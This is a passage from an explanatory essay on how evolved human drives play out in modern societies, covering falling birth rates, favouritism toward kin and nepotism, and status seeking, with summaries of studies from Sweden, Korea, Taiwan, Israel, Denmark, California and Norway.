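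They then estimated each person's long-term genetic success. For every living descendant, they multiplied the number of children that descendant could still expect to have, at Sweden's 2009 birth and death rates, by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, then added up the results. A grandchild expected to have one more child, for example, added a quarter to the total. This total correlated at 0.84 with the person's own number of children, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Yet people in the cohort averaged only 1.7 children, far below the number that would have left the most descendants.

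This is strong evidence against the idea that small modern families are a long-term genetic strategy, though it comes from one part of one country with a generous welfare state. Some of the social benefit may not come from family size itself, because parents who chose to have few children may have been more ambitious for them, or different in other ways that the registers don't record. Goodman and colleagues expect the social effects to be larger in less equal countries.

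### Wealth and births within rich countries

Rich countries have fewer births than poor ones, but most studies that follow the same people over time find that wealth makes births more likely, though it doesn't raise them close to the number that would maximise fitness. Researchers had long found the opposite within countries, with richer people having fewer children, and some evolutionary psychologists treated this as proof that human reproductive behaviour no longer works as it evolved to.

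*The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* (Stulp, Sear and colleagues, 2016) uses a survey that has followed Americans born between 1957 and 1964 since 1979. Women with higher lifetime incomes had fewer surviving children, apparently more because having children lowered their pay than because high pay put them off having children. Among white women, income was low in the year before the survey recorded a birth, but income two or three years earlier generally made no difference. White women with higher net worth (what they owned minus what they owed) were also more likely to go on to have a first or second child.

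White men with higher incomes were more likely to have a first and a second child. But in nearly every group that Stulp and colleagues studied, people with more wealth were less likely to have a third.

Two-child families were also unusually common. Stulp and colleagues calculated how many families of each size there would be if everyone had children at the same average rate and differences in family size were due to chance. White Americans had about twice as many two-child families as this predicted, and fewer people than predicted had one child or none. So most people in this cohort wanted to be parents, money helped them become parents, and they then stopped at the same number of children as their neighbours.

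The link between income and births may be getting stronger in some places. The Institute for Family Studies describes a study of tens of millions of Dutch records in which men and women with higher incomes had higher birth rates, and the gap widened between 2008 and 2022. The institute has an interest in this result because it favours policies to raise births, but the records cover a large population and the finding is consistent with the American one.

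### Competition for schooling in South Korea

South Korea has the lowest birth rate of any large economy and exceptionally high spending on education. About three-quarters of schoolchildren take private lessons, many of them in cram schools called *hagwons*, which some teenagers attend until midnight. Families spend an average of 9.2% of their income on each child's education. In *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2023) argue that the low birth rate and the high spending are connected, because parents want their children to do well compared with other people's children.

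To test whether families respond to each other's spending, researchers studied curfews that some regions imposed on hagwons, requiring them to close at 10 or 11 p.m. The curfews mostly affected teenagers from richer families, since few poorer children were still in class that late. When the richest 15% of families spent 10% less on private education, poorer families in the region also reduced the share of their total spending that went to it, by about half a percentage point from an average of around 6%. That is a large response for families the curfews hardly affected, but the estimate is imprecise and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationwide changes from year to year.

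In their model, the satisfaction that parents get from their children is

φ(*n*) log(*h*′ − χ*h̃*′).

Here *n* is the number of children, and φ(*n*) rises with each additional child, but by less each time. *h*′ is the child's future earning power, *h̃*′ is that of other people's children, and χ is how much the comparison matters. If χ is zero, parents care only about how their own child does, but if it is above zero, every improvement in other children's prospects reduces the amount inside the brackets. Because the formula takes the logarithm of that amount, extra tutoring is worth more to parents when the amount is small. So when one family buys lessons, others have more reason to buy them too. Relative positions change much less than spending does, and each child becomes more expensive to raise.

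Kim and colleagues fitted the model to Korean data and then removed the competition over education by setting χ to zero. Births in the model rose by 28%, and childlessness in the poorest fifth of families fell from about 5% to under 1%. Poor families suffer most from the competition because the same lessons take a larger share of their income. This helps explain why the poorest Korean couples in the study averaged 1.80 children and the richest 2.03.

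The 28% figure is for couples in which the woman was born between 1970 and 1975, and they had 1.9 children on average. The same increase would still leave today's Korean rate of 0.76 below one child per woman. The model also leaves out marriage, so it can't account for people who have no children because they never find a partner. Competition over schooling probably explains a real part of the Korean decline, but not most of the gap between 0.76 and 2.1.

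Both motives in the model are old. Korean parents want their children to thrive and to rank well, and before industrialization, high rank usually helped a family raise more children. Kim and colleagues calculate that a 22% tax on private education, together with a modest monthly child allowance, would raise births by 11% and cut education spending by 39%. Parents would be better off on average, but later generations would be less skilled and poorer.

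### Contraception and other goals

A common explanation for low birth rates is that evolution gave people a desire for sex, which used to result in children until contraception separated the two. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists a version of this hypothesis in which selection never shaped people to choose the best family size. On another view, people have always weighed children against other things they want, and modern conditions have changed the result.

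The timing of the fertility decline is evidence against contraception as its main cause. White American women had about seven children each in 1810, four by 1880 and two by 1933, according to Goldin, but American regulators didn't approve the contraceptive pill until 1960. Some of the early decline happened because parents no longer needed extra births as insurance against deaths. In 1870 women averaged 4.55 births, and 3.41 of those children lived to age five. By 1920 births had fallen by about 1.4, to 3.17, while surviving children had fallen by only about 0.5, to 2.88. But by 1935 the number of surviving children had also fallen to about two. Births then rose to 3.74 per woman in 1957, although couples still knew how to prevent them.

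Goldin concludes that access to contraception and abortion is "never sufficient and not always necessary" for births to fall, but research on American states that banned the sale of contraceptives suggests that the pill sped up the decline in the 1960s. When single women could later get it, they could put off marriage, stay in education and start careers. Among women graduates born in 1955, 28% never had a child, compared with 17.5% of those born in 1974. Many of the older group may have wanted children as much as anyone, but Goldin suspects that they waited too long because few people then knew how quickly fertility falls with age.

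Kaj Sotala's essay *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* uses evidence from foragers, mainly drawn from the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*, to argue for the role of competing goals. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children because parents constantly moving through dangerous forest couldn't look after more. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, women often had several brief relationships before settling with a partner, and commonly buried the babies from those relationships at birth. Two anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo, 54 of which ended in infanticide.

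A newborn also dies if everyone ignores it, so a desire for sex could never have been enough to produce surviving children. People must always have had a separate desire to keep and raise them. Sotala adds that foragers, for whom children are a burden when moving, tend to have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. Modern parents are more like foragers, because their children cost a lot and earn nothing for twenty years.

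The evidence on infanticide shows that people without modern contraception can limit their families drastically. It comes from a few societies, some of them under severe pressure when anthropologists arrived, so it doesn't establish how common the practice was in the human past. Less brutal methods exist too. According to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where there are more predators, which delays the next conception.

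One weakness of this explanation is that almost any number of children can be described as the result of a trade-off. It can be tested when it predicts how births respond to costs, and those predictions are fairly accurate. Wealthier Americans were more likely to have a first and second child, and Korean couples seem to have fewer children when schooling costs more. A theory based only on sex and contraception doesn't explain why having exactly two children is so popular, or why most people who could easily avoid having children have them anyway. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78% had or wanted them.

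The commenter leogao replied to Sotala that people still have their evolved drives, but those drives now lead to fewer and fewer children. Leogao also guessed that even foragers have enough children to replace themselves, and noted that taboos against infanticide are also part of human history. The guess is reasonable. *Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* reports that industrialised populations generally have much lower fertility than small-scale societies that don't deliberately limit births. The demographer Nancy Howell found that !Kung women had four to five children on average.

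Sotala accepted leogao's main point but thought falling birth rates mattered less than the fact that most people still want children, partly because the fall is recent and might not continue. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found a downward trend in 219 countries and no levelling off in any of them.

The number of children who survive has changed less than the number of births. The human population grew extremely slowly for most of prehistory, so on average only slightly more than two of a woman's children can have lived to become parents. A modern couple with two children comes close to that. But a forager mother who lost half her children, or gave up a baby she couldn't carry, probably raised about as many as her circumstances allowed. The Swedish families could have raised several more, and the state would have helped to feed and school them.

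## Kin recognition and favouritism towards relatives

People also help relatives who aren't their children. They lend a brother the deposit for a flat, take in an orphaned niece or leave money to a grandson they seldom see. Inclusive fitness theory explains when natural selection would favour such help.

### When helping a relative pays

Suppose a rare gene variant makes people help their siblings, and a woman who carries it gives up *c* children of her own so that her brother can have *b* more. Each child she forgoes would have had a one-in-two chance of inheriting the variant, so the variant loses ½*c* copies on average. Her brother has a chance *r* of having inherited the variant from the same parent. If he did, each of his extra children has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it, so the variant gains ½*rb* copies on average. The variant spreads if the gain exceeds the loss, which simplifies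 to Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*.

The value of *r* comes from the family tree. Two siblings are two births apart through their mother, and each birth halves the chance of sharing a particular gene, so this route contributes a quarter. The route through their father adds another quarter, for a total of one half. First cousins are four births apart through each of two shared grandparents, so their relatedness is 1/16 + 1/16, or one eighth.

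An act of help might leave the giver with one fewer child and the recipient with three more. If the recipient is a full sibling, *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the giver's loss of 1, so selection favours the help. Selection works against the same help for a half-sibling (0.25 × 3 = 0.75) or a first cousin (0.125 × 3 = 0.375). The size of the giver's loss also matters, so selection can favour a small sacrifice for a cousin but not a very large one for a brother.

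Under the rule, someone sharing a loaf between a brother and an equally hungry cousin should keep feeding the brother until the next slice would do the cousin more than four times as much good as it would do the brother. The rule therefore doesn't imply that people should divide what they have in proportion to relatedness.

### How people recognise siblings

People can't see genes, so a disposition to favour relatives has to depend on cues. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argue that people can't learn from experience which cues indicate a sibling, because a child would already have to know who its relatives were to discover that a cue goes with relatedness. They propose that people instead evolved to use two cues that were reliable among foragers. One is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. The other is the number of years two children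 live together while their parents are looking after them. This second cue matters most to younger siblings, who weren't alive to see their mother nurse the older ones.

More than 600 people described their families and answered questions about how much they helped a particular sibling, how disgusting they would find sexual contact with that sibling, and how wrong they thought sibling incest between other people was. Lieberman and colleagues expected the same cues to affect both helping and disgust, because close relatives are good people to help but bad mates. Children whose parents are close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene.

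The longer people had lived with an older sibling, the more they helped that sibling and the more disgust they felt at the thought of sex with them. People who had seen their mother caring for a baby sibling scored high on both towards that sibling, however long the two had lived together. In 128 pairs of a participant and a younger sibling, having seen the mother with the baby correlated with helping at 0.32, and still at 0.22 after controlling for years lived together. Years together correlated with helping at 0.24, but this fell to 0.04 after controlling for having seen the mother with the baby.

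Lieberman and colleagues found that the longer people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, the more strongly they disapproved of incest. They found no such link for siblings of the same sex, although only 30 people took part in that comparison. Years together also did not predict generosity to people outside the pair. These results are hard to explain by family atmosphere alone. If stable, traditional families kept children at home longer and taught them to be helpful and strict about sex, disapproval should rise with years spent living with any sibling, and generosity to others should rise too. However, the data are self-reported, and children could not be randomly assigned to families.

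Growing up together mattered more than what people believed about their relatedness. The number of years participants had lived with a sibling predicted helping and sexual aversion even when they believed that the sibling was adopted or a stepsibling. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* likewise reports that shared residence influences sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does. It also reviews evidence for physical cues of kinship, including experiments in which people were kinder to others whose faces resembled their own.

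Cousins, aunts and uncles usually live elsewhere, so children depend much more on adults to tell them who these relatives are. The categories for these relatives differ between languages. In some, a father's brother's sons are called "brothers". Zulu has separate terms for a mother's sister and a father's sister, while in English both are aunts.

### Unrelated children who grow up together

If shared childhood is a cue to kinship, it should also affect unrelated children who grow up together. The Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. Sigmund Freud thought instead that incestuous desire comes first and the taboo exists to suppress it. Wolf's *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos* treats several marriage customs as natural experiments that test these views.

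The largest of these comes from northern Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl and raised her to marry their son. Local people called this a minor marriage. In a major marriage, the couple first met on their wedding day. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) summarises Wolf's results from more than 14,000 marriages. Major marriages produced 25% more children, and minor marriages were two and a half times as likely to end in divorce. Girls adopted at a younger age went on to have fewer children and were more likely to divorce, especially if they were adopted before the age of three.

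Minor marriages also had less prestige, and an adopted girl might well resent a family that had treated her worse than its son. These disadvantages could explain some of the difference. They explain the effect of age less easily, though a girl adopted early also had longer to build up resentment. Couples in minor marriages still had more than four children on average. Shor and Simchai reasonably conclude that growing up together reduced attraction but did not eliminate it.

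The other well-known case is the Israeli kibbutz, where children of the same age grew up together in communal children's houses. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages from 211 kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same peer group, about 0.5%, where he had expected roughly 4%. None of those 14 couples had spent the whole of their first six years together. But marriage records don't show whom people desired, and most young people from kibbutzim met plenty of other potential partners in the army after school.

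Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had spent at least their first six years in a kibbutz peer group. A third reported strong attraction to at least one peer, and another 20% moderate attraction. Just over 43% were indifferent, and only two people, both women, reported anything like aversion. Yet only three people had had full consensual sex with a peer. Half the interviewees mentioned not wanting to damage the group, and many had learned that such relationships were wrong. One woman recalled people asking whether her relationship with a classmate was incest. Shor and Simchai suggest that members of any small, close group they can't leave avoid affairs because a failed one would be so awkward.

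These interviews are strong evidence against a general aversion among kibbutz peers, but weaker evidence that a shared childhood had no effect. Interviewees had about six peers of the opposite sex on average, and were counted as attracted to peers if they had been attracted to any one of them. Several said they had been less drawn to peers than to outsiders. The researchers found participants partly through acquaintances, and some interviewees were recalling their teens half a century later. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel later reported in *Kinship on the Kibbutz* (2012) that the longer peers had lived together, the more they helped each other and the stronger their sexual aversion to one another.

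Kibbutz children also lacked one of the two cues, because they hadn't seen their own mothers nursing their classmates. They went to their separate parents every afternoon. On Lieberman's theory, they should have felt less aversion to classmates than to siblings, and some said they did. Shor and Simchai defended their findings against critics in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012), and the argument about the kibbutzim continues. The Taiwanese evidence is better because it includes thousands of couples whose families made them marry.

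### Enduring pain for a relative

Many people say they would do more for a brother than for a cousin, but saying so requires no sacrifice. *Kinship and altruism* (Madsen, Tunney and colleagues, 2007) tested how much pain people would endure to help someone. Participants held a position used in ski training, sitting against a wall with their thighs level and no chair beneath them. It becomes increasingly painful, especially after about 100 seconds. The longer they held it, the more money went to a particular person, whose identity they knew before they started.

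In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40 pence for every 20 seconds they held out, on different days for different recipients. The experimenters chose each relative from a list of the student's relatives, all aged 16 to 45 and living elsewhere, and sent them a cheque. Students held out longest for themselves, then for parents and siblings, and then for grandparents, aunts, uncles, nieces and nephews. On average they held out at least as long for cousins as for that last group, and the men held out longer for cousins.

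A second experiment, with 40 students in London, added a best friend and a children's charity as recipients. Students again made less effort for more distant relatives, though this time they made about as much effort for parents and siblings as for themselves. The researchers also ran the test with Zulu participants in South Africa. People in both cultures endured more pain for closer relatives, but not in exact proportion to relatedness.

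The sums were small, and the experiment can't separate relatedness from affection, because people usually feel closest to the relatives they grew up with. If people recognise siblings by having shared a childhood, that affection is probably how the drive to favour kin works. Madsen and colleagues add evidence from two very different kinship systems that people will endure pain to benefit close kin, even when they could end it at any moment by standing up.

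### Inheritance and money sent home

Wills involve far larger sums. Madsen and colleagues cite research from industrial societies in which people left their relatives shares broadly in line with relatedness. Wills are useful evidence because the dead can't receive favours in return, although the living may promise an inheritance to get attention in old age. French parents must leave at least half their estate to an only child, so a French will is weaker evidence of what the parent wanted than one from a country where people can leave their estate to anyone. Spouses usually inherit a great deal too, even though they aren't genetic relatives, but they are often the other parent of the same children.

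Migrants send money to relatives, and love is only part of the reason. The World Bank estimated that people working abroad sent about $656 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2023, far more than those countries received in aid. In *Motivations to Remit* (1985), the economists Robert E. B. Lucas and Oded Stark found that families in Botswana with cattle at risk from drought received more when drought came, which fits both concern for relatives and a family insurance arrangement. Sons also sent more to parents with larger herds, which they might hope to inherit. Modern banking lets a nurse in London pay her nephew's school fees in Manila within minutes, so distance is now much less of an obstacle to helping kin.

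### Choosing a chief executive from the family

Owners of family firms often have to choose between a relative and a more qualified stranger to run the business. Comparing profits under the two choices would be misleading, because a family may be keener to appoint a son when the business is doing well. In *Inside the Family Firm*, Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child.

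Danish firms appointed a relative as the next chief executive 29.4% of the time when the departing chief's firstborn child was a girl and 39% when it was a boy. The sex of a child born decades earlier shouldn't otherwise affect the firm's performance, so any later difference in profits should come from the extra family appointments. If a family successor lowers profitability by four percentage points, firms with a firstborn son should do about 0.4 points worse on average, because they make about ten more family appointments per hundred. Dividing the observed difference in profits by the difference in appointments gives the effect of appointing a relative.

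By this method, Bennedsen and colleagues estimated that family successions cut operating profit, as a share of assets, by at least four percentage points. The drop was largest in fast-growing industries, larger firms and sectors with highly skilled workers. The estimate applies only to firms that chose a relative because the first child was a boy and would otherwise have hired an outsider. Other heirs, such as a gifted daughter who had run the factory for ten years, might do well.

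Many owners evidently gave up income, knowingly or not, to keep control in the family. They may have wanted to help a child, to see their name survive or to have someone they trusted in charge, but we can't tell from the accounts which of these motives they had. Relatedness can't explain the preference for sons, since a daughter carries as many of her father's genes as a son does. The drive to help kin may lead owners to favour their children, but custom strongly influences which child gets the firm.

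### Jobs at a parent's workplace

Most parents have no company to hand over, but many can help a child get a job. Kramarz and Nordström Skans (2013), in *When Strong Ties are Strong*, followed nearly 600,000 people who left Swedish schools and universities between 1988 and 1995. Among those whose parents were not self-employed, about 10% found their first stable job at a parent's workplace. The figure was 14% for those with only compulsory schooling and 3.2% for university graduates.

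A carpenter's son who trains as a carpenter might end up at his father's workshop without his father's help. To allow for this, the researchers compared each graduate with classmates who had taken the same course at the same school in the same year. Having a parent at a workplace raised the chance of starting there by six percentage points, compared with a classmate's chance of about half a percent. The effect was nine points for the least educated and under two for university graduates. It was also larger for people with poor grades, and larger overall when unemployment was high and young people most needed help.

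In a summary of their research, Kramarz and Skans report that graduates followed parents only into workplaces where the parents still worked, not into other branches of the same firm or workplaces the parents had left. A shared talent or taste for the work would probably have led some graduates to those other workplaces as well.

Employers gained from these arrangements too. They hired the children of well-paid, long-serving staff more often, perhaps because they expected reliable parents to have reliable children. These children started on lower pay than comparable recruits but stayed longer, and their wages caught up within about three years. The parent's wage growth fell sharply just as the child joined. The records don't show whether parents had recommended their children or accepted smaller raises in exchange for the hire, but they are consistent with parents giving up some pay to get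 a child started.

Similar patterns appear in North America. Corak and Piraino (2011), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers*, found that about 40% of young Canadian men had at some time worked for an employer of their father's. Matthew Staiger's research on 48 million Americans, described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Children Working at the Same Employer as Their Parents Saw Persistent Increases* (2025), found that 29% had worked for a parent's employer by age 30. Taking a first job there raised initial earnings by 24%, mostly by getting young people into better-paying firms. Only 19% of those who worked for a parent's employer had a parent among the firm's top 1% of earners, so most of the parents were probably ordinary employees.

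This help still achieves what parents care about, but it is doubtful that it still increases the number of grandchildren. In the Swedish family records, a better social position didn't lead to more descendants.

### Rules against favouring relatives

Large organisations have tried for centuries to stop their members from favouring kin. Imperial China barred officials from serving in their home provinces, where many relatives would have wanted favours. The Catholic Church required priests to be celibate, which helped stop them from passing church property to legitimate children. Popes gave offices and incomes to their nephews instead, and the word "nepotism" comes from the Italian for nephew. Innocent XII banned the practice only in 1692.

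In 1967 the United States Congress prohibited federal officials from appointing relatives, including first cousins and in-laws, to agencies they work in or control. But in 2017 the Justice Department decided that the law didn't apply to White House staff, which allowed President Trump to make his son-in-law a senior adviser. In Sweden, the effect of a parent's presence on hiring was smaller in the public sector than in private firms. Kramarz and Nordström Skans think public employers are probably less free in how they hire, though they note that much Swedish public hiring is also informal.

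Rules against nepotism limit what people can do for relatives at work, but they don't necessarily make people care less about their family. For example, an official who is barred from hiring an unemployed daughter can still pay her rent.

From about the sixth century, the Western Church increasingly forbade marriage between relatives, and by the eleventh century the ban reached as far as sixth cousins. The Fourth Lateran Council cut it back to third cousins in 1215. Cousin marriage keeps land and loyalty within a clan, so a ban forces families to look outside it for partners. Jonathan Schulz, Duman Bahrami-Rad and colleagues argued in *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (2019) that the Church's ban broke up Europe's clans and left smaller, more independent households.

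Schulz and colleagues estimated how many centuries each country's population had spent under the Church before 1500, and compared this with the strength of its traditional kinship ties, measured by customs such as cousin marriage, polygamy and extended families living together. Populations with longer exposure tended to have weaker kinship ties and to be more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. Diplomats in New York from countries with strong kinship ties left more parking tickets unpaid while they had immunity. Schulz and colleagues found related patterns among regions within Europe and among the children of immigrants, who had grown up under the same national institutions.

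The Church didn't choose its territories at random, and they also differed from other places in their laws, farming and later wealth. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, but we can't observe how the same places would have developed without the marriage bans. Enforcement was also uneven, and rich families could often obtain exemptions. The link between kinship customs and trust in strangers looks solid, but how much the Church contributed to it is less certain.

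### A weaker drive or fewer relatives

If Europeans have looser ties with their cousins than people in clan societies do, they may have a weaker drive to favour kin, or they may direct the same drive at fewer people. The measures used by Schulz and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, because people can trust strangers and still be devoted to their siblings. A generally weaker drive should reduce devotion to children and siblings as well as to cousins.

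There is little sign that industrial modernity has weakened favouritism towards relatives. Germans in the survey by Pick and colleagues rated caring for family nearly as highly as people in China did, and most Western parents have been spending more time with their children. In Madsen's study, both British students and Zulu participants put up with pain for close kin.

Scandinavian families concentrate their favours on their children. In an early draft of the Danish study, Bennedsen and colleagues compared departing chief executives who had one child with those who had none. Having a child raised the share of firms that passed to children by 9.4 percentage points and lowered the share that passed to other relatives by 5.1 points. Among Swedish graduates, 10% started at a parent's workplace, while only 1.7% of those not working with a parent or sibling started at an aunt's or uncle's. Aunts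 and uncles are half as closely related as parents and often just as senior at work, so we would expect a smaller gap if only relatedness and opportunity mattered. However, concentrating help on the closest relative is consistent with Hamilton's rule, and neither study includes a clan society for comparison.

The way people recognise kin gives another reason to expect them to favour a narrower set of relatives today. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that among foragers, who moved between camps, children would have lived with cousins some of the time and come to feel a weaker version of what they felt for siblings. A child in a Stockholm flat who sees her cousins only at Christmas gets hardly any of the cues from them that she gets from her brother. She can therefore have the same inherited disposition as a child in a clan compound and still care about fewer relatives.

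## Status seeking and its modern markers

A brother will usually help his sister whether or not she is good at anything, but people outside the family are harder to impress, and most of us put a lot of effort into it. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines *status* as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems useful to them. Power differs from status because it comes from control over things such as jobs and money. A manager who got her post through her uncle can sack people who have no respect for her. Being liked is also different, since someone can have many friends who would all go to another person first for advice.

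### Prestige and dominance

*Dominance* is status that someone takes by force or threat, and *prestige* is status that others give freely for skill or generosity. Many social animals have dominance hierarchies. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) that prestige grew out of the human ability to learn from others.

*Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) explains how admiration benefits skilled people, and so why selection could favour wanting it. A young forager who copies the best hunter in camp will eat better than one who copies at random. But the best hunter is hard to identify, because large animals are scarce and scattered, so a good hunter can fail for weeks while a poor one gets lucky. It is quicker to see whom everyone else watches, listens to and copies. The learner then has to get close to that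 person, and offers deference and favours in exchange for access.

The theory requires prestige to go to people with real skill, and the evidence for this is mixed. Among Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a reputation for hunting were better at archery, could pull a stronger bow and knew more animal calls, though they didn't have sharper eyesight. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, men who knew more about medicinal plants had no more prestige than others. However, villagers in that study were naming "important" men, and 72% of their choices went to men with formal positions, so the results partly reflected who held office. Anderson and colleagues also cite experiments in which overconfident people seemed more competent than they were and gained status as a result.

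Dominance still exists in modern societies. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in humans*, suggest that social norms and coalitions limit what people can get by coercion alone, but that institutional authority tends to bring out dominance. Junior doctors in a hospital may seek out one surgeon for advice and obey another because he writes their references. Researchers disagree about how much lasting influence intimidation brings.

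### Local standards and the fear of losing face

If people learn what to admire by watching their neighbours, the drive for status doesn't need a fixed list of admirable things. As Tsimane society changes, so do some of its sources of status. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe research in which good hunters still won respect, but schooling and fluent Spanish predicted who could settle a dispute at a village meeting, and hunting skill no longer did. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* also lists skill in dealing with markets and towns among the sources of men's prestige, alongside hunting and public speaking. Tsimane men who earn more spend a larger share of their income on conspicuous items such as watches and radios.

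Anderson and colleagues cite a survey of 1,500 office workers in which seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander title. File clerks, for example, preferred to be called "data storage specialists". The respondents didn't actually have to give up any pay, but their preference makes sense if everyone can see a title but not a payslip.

Status also depends on a person's *reference group*, the people they compare themselves with. In surveys by economists, many people preferred a lower salary if it meant earning more than everyone else instead of less. They cared much less about having more holiday than others, which is harder to show off.

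People feel pride when they rise in others' esteem, and shame or anger when they fall. A review of 208 experiments found that tasks in which others might judge people badly raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as tasks without that threat. In a study of killings in Detroit, the most common trigger of fatal fights between men was a threat to status, often in an argument over something as trivial as whose turn it was at a pool table. High status doesn't seem to satisfy the desire for it, since people who have it react most strongly to the prospect of losing it.

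### Evidence that the desire is universal

In surveys from 123 countries, people who felt respected were consistently more satisfied with their lives. This is a correlation, and cheerful people may simply notice more respect. Anderson and colleagues call the cross-cultural research scant, though its findings are consistent with the surveys. In an experiment in five countries, people gave up money to receive applause, but their willingness to do so varied by country. Cheng and colleagues (2013) report that even the most egalitarian forager groups have differences in rank, though social norms partly suppress them.

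Some psychologists think people want status only as a way to be accepted. Anderson and colleagues reply that status predicted well-being or health, even after controlling for acceptance, in every study they reviewed that measured both. People also do things for status that make them less likeable, such as boasting and avoiding asking for help, although asking can make the helper like them more.

When experimenters let people choose their rank, a minority choose a low one, which is harder to explain. Later experiments found that people tended to do this when they thought the group expected it of them. That explanation is plausible because people who claim more rank than others think they deserve are likely to lose respect.

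### Status and reproduction before industry

The desire for status could have evolved if high rank tended to bring more surviving children. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) tested for this link by combining 288 results from 46 studies. The studies measured men's status by physical strength or size, hunting ability, wealth or political influence. They measured reproductive success by outcomes such as the number of wives, births and surviving children.

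The overall correlation was 0.19, with a margin of error from 0.09 to 0.31. Status therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation (0.19 squared), so knowing a particular headman's status helps little in predicting how many children he will have. But selection can shape a trait through a small advantage that persists for many generations.

Men's status was correlated with reproductive success even among foragers, many of whom share meat widely and resist anyone who tries to give orders. The correlation was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who grow crops in small gardens, 0.18 among farmers with ploughs and 0.29 among herders, and these differences were not statistically significant. The results therefore don't support the idea that status mattered little for reproduction until farming made some families rich. In other primates, the correlation between a male's rank and his mating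 success was 0.80. Men gained much less from rank, even in the results that covered only mating success.

In general, high-status men had more partners and fathered more children, but status was less strongly linked to their children's survival. The studies can't show that status itself caused these differences, because strength and health might give a man both more influence and more children. Results also varied between similar societies. Yanomamö warriors in the Amazon had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors did not. The analysis covers only men, so it provides no evidence about what women gained from status.

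According to von Rueden and Jaeggi, several studies of industrial societies have found that richer men have slightly more children, largely because poorer men are more likely to have none. But in the Swedish family records, people with a better social position did not have more descendants. Status may therefore have lost much of its reproductive benefit, which was small to begin with.

### Colleagues' pay in California

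In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees on a searchable website. In *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues used the site to test whether people care how their pay compares with their coworkers'. They emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site, then surveyed all the staff a few days later.

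Their model of job satisfaction is

*S* = *u*(*w*) + *v*(*w* − *m*) + *e*.

Here *w* is a worker's own pay, *m* is the typical pay of colleagues, and *e* covers individual differences in taste. The first term is the satisfaction from the pay itself, and the second is the satisfaction or annoyance from the comparison. Before looking at the site, workers are assumed to think they earn about as much as their colleagues, so the second term is zero. Looking up salaries changes a worker's estimate of *m* without changing *w*, which isolates the effect of the comparison.

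A worker with no interest in rank might welcome the news that colleagues earn more, because it suggests that a pay rise is possible.

The email increased the share of staff who had used the salary site from 19% to nearly half. Of those at the Los Angeles campus who looked because of the email, 87% checked salaries in their own department, while only about a quarter looked up people at other campuses or the university's best-known employees. Among the 6,411 people in the main analysis, those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of them who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. People above the median did not become more satisfied. Rank within the department mattered more than the size of the pay gap, and the effect was strongest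 in the lowest-paid quarter.

These figures average over everyone who got the email, including the many who never visited the site. If the whole effect came from the extra 28% who visited because of the email, it was about 3.6 times as large for them. Card and colleagues treat that larger estimate as an upper limit for staff in general, since the people who looked probably cared more about relative pay.

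Only about one in five employees answered the survey, and those who got the email were less likely to answer. But a dummy email about top administrators' pay reduced responses by a similar amount, so the salary information probably wasn't what discouraged people from answering. A bigger problem is that the measure of satisfaction included a question about whether pay was fair, so a low-paid administrator could have scored low because she minded her rank or because she thought the university was treating her unfairly.

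### Neighbours' tax returns in Norway

Norwegians have had access to one another's tax records since the nineteenth century, but until the records went online in 2001, they had to look through a book at a local office during a three-week period. According to the American Economic Association's *Peeking on others' paychecks* (2020), the economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia studied the effects of the change using surveys from 1985 to 2013, comparing people who had good internet access with people who did not.

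Before 2001, the link between income and happiness followed the same trend in both groups. Afterwards, among people with good access, it became 29% stronger, and the link between income and life satisfaction became 21% stronger. Perez-Truglia found no such change in Germany, where tax records are private, so the recession of that period is an unlikely explanation.

In Norway, richer people seem to have gained some happiness from the comparison, whereas better-paid staff in California gained none. One possible reason is that rich Norwegians could now expect their neighbours to look them up and see their rank, whereas the Californian staff discovered theirs privately. Most searches were for people who weren't famous, probably friends and relatives. Since 2014, people have been able to find out who has searched for them, and the number of searches has fallen steeply.

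### Platinum cards in Indonesia

People who buy luxury goods may want status, or they may just like well-made things. *Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman et al., 2017) separated the two motives with the help of a large Indonesian bank. The bank's platinum credit card normally required an annual income of about $35,500, more than eight times the requirement for its gold card. The researchers offered some gold-card customers an upgrade to platinum, and others the same benefits on a plain-looking card at the same price.

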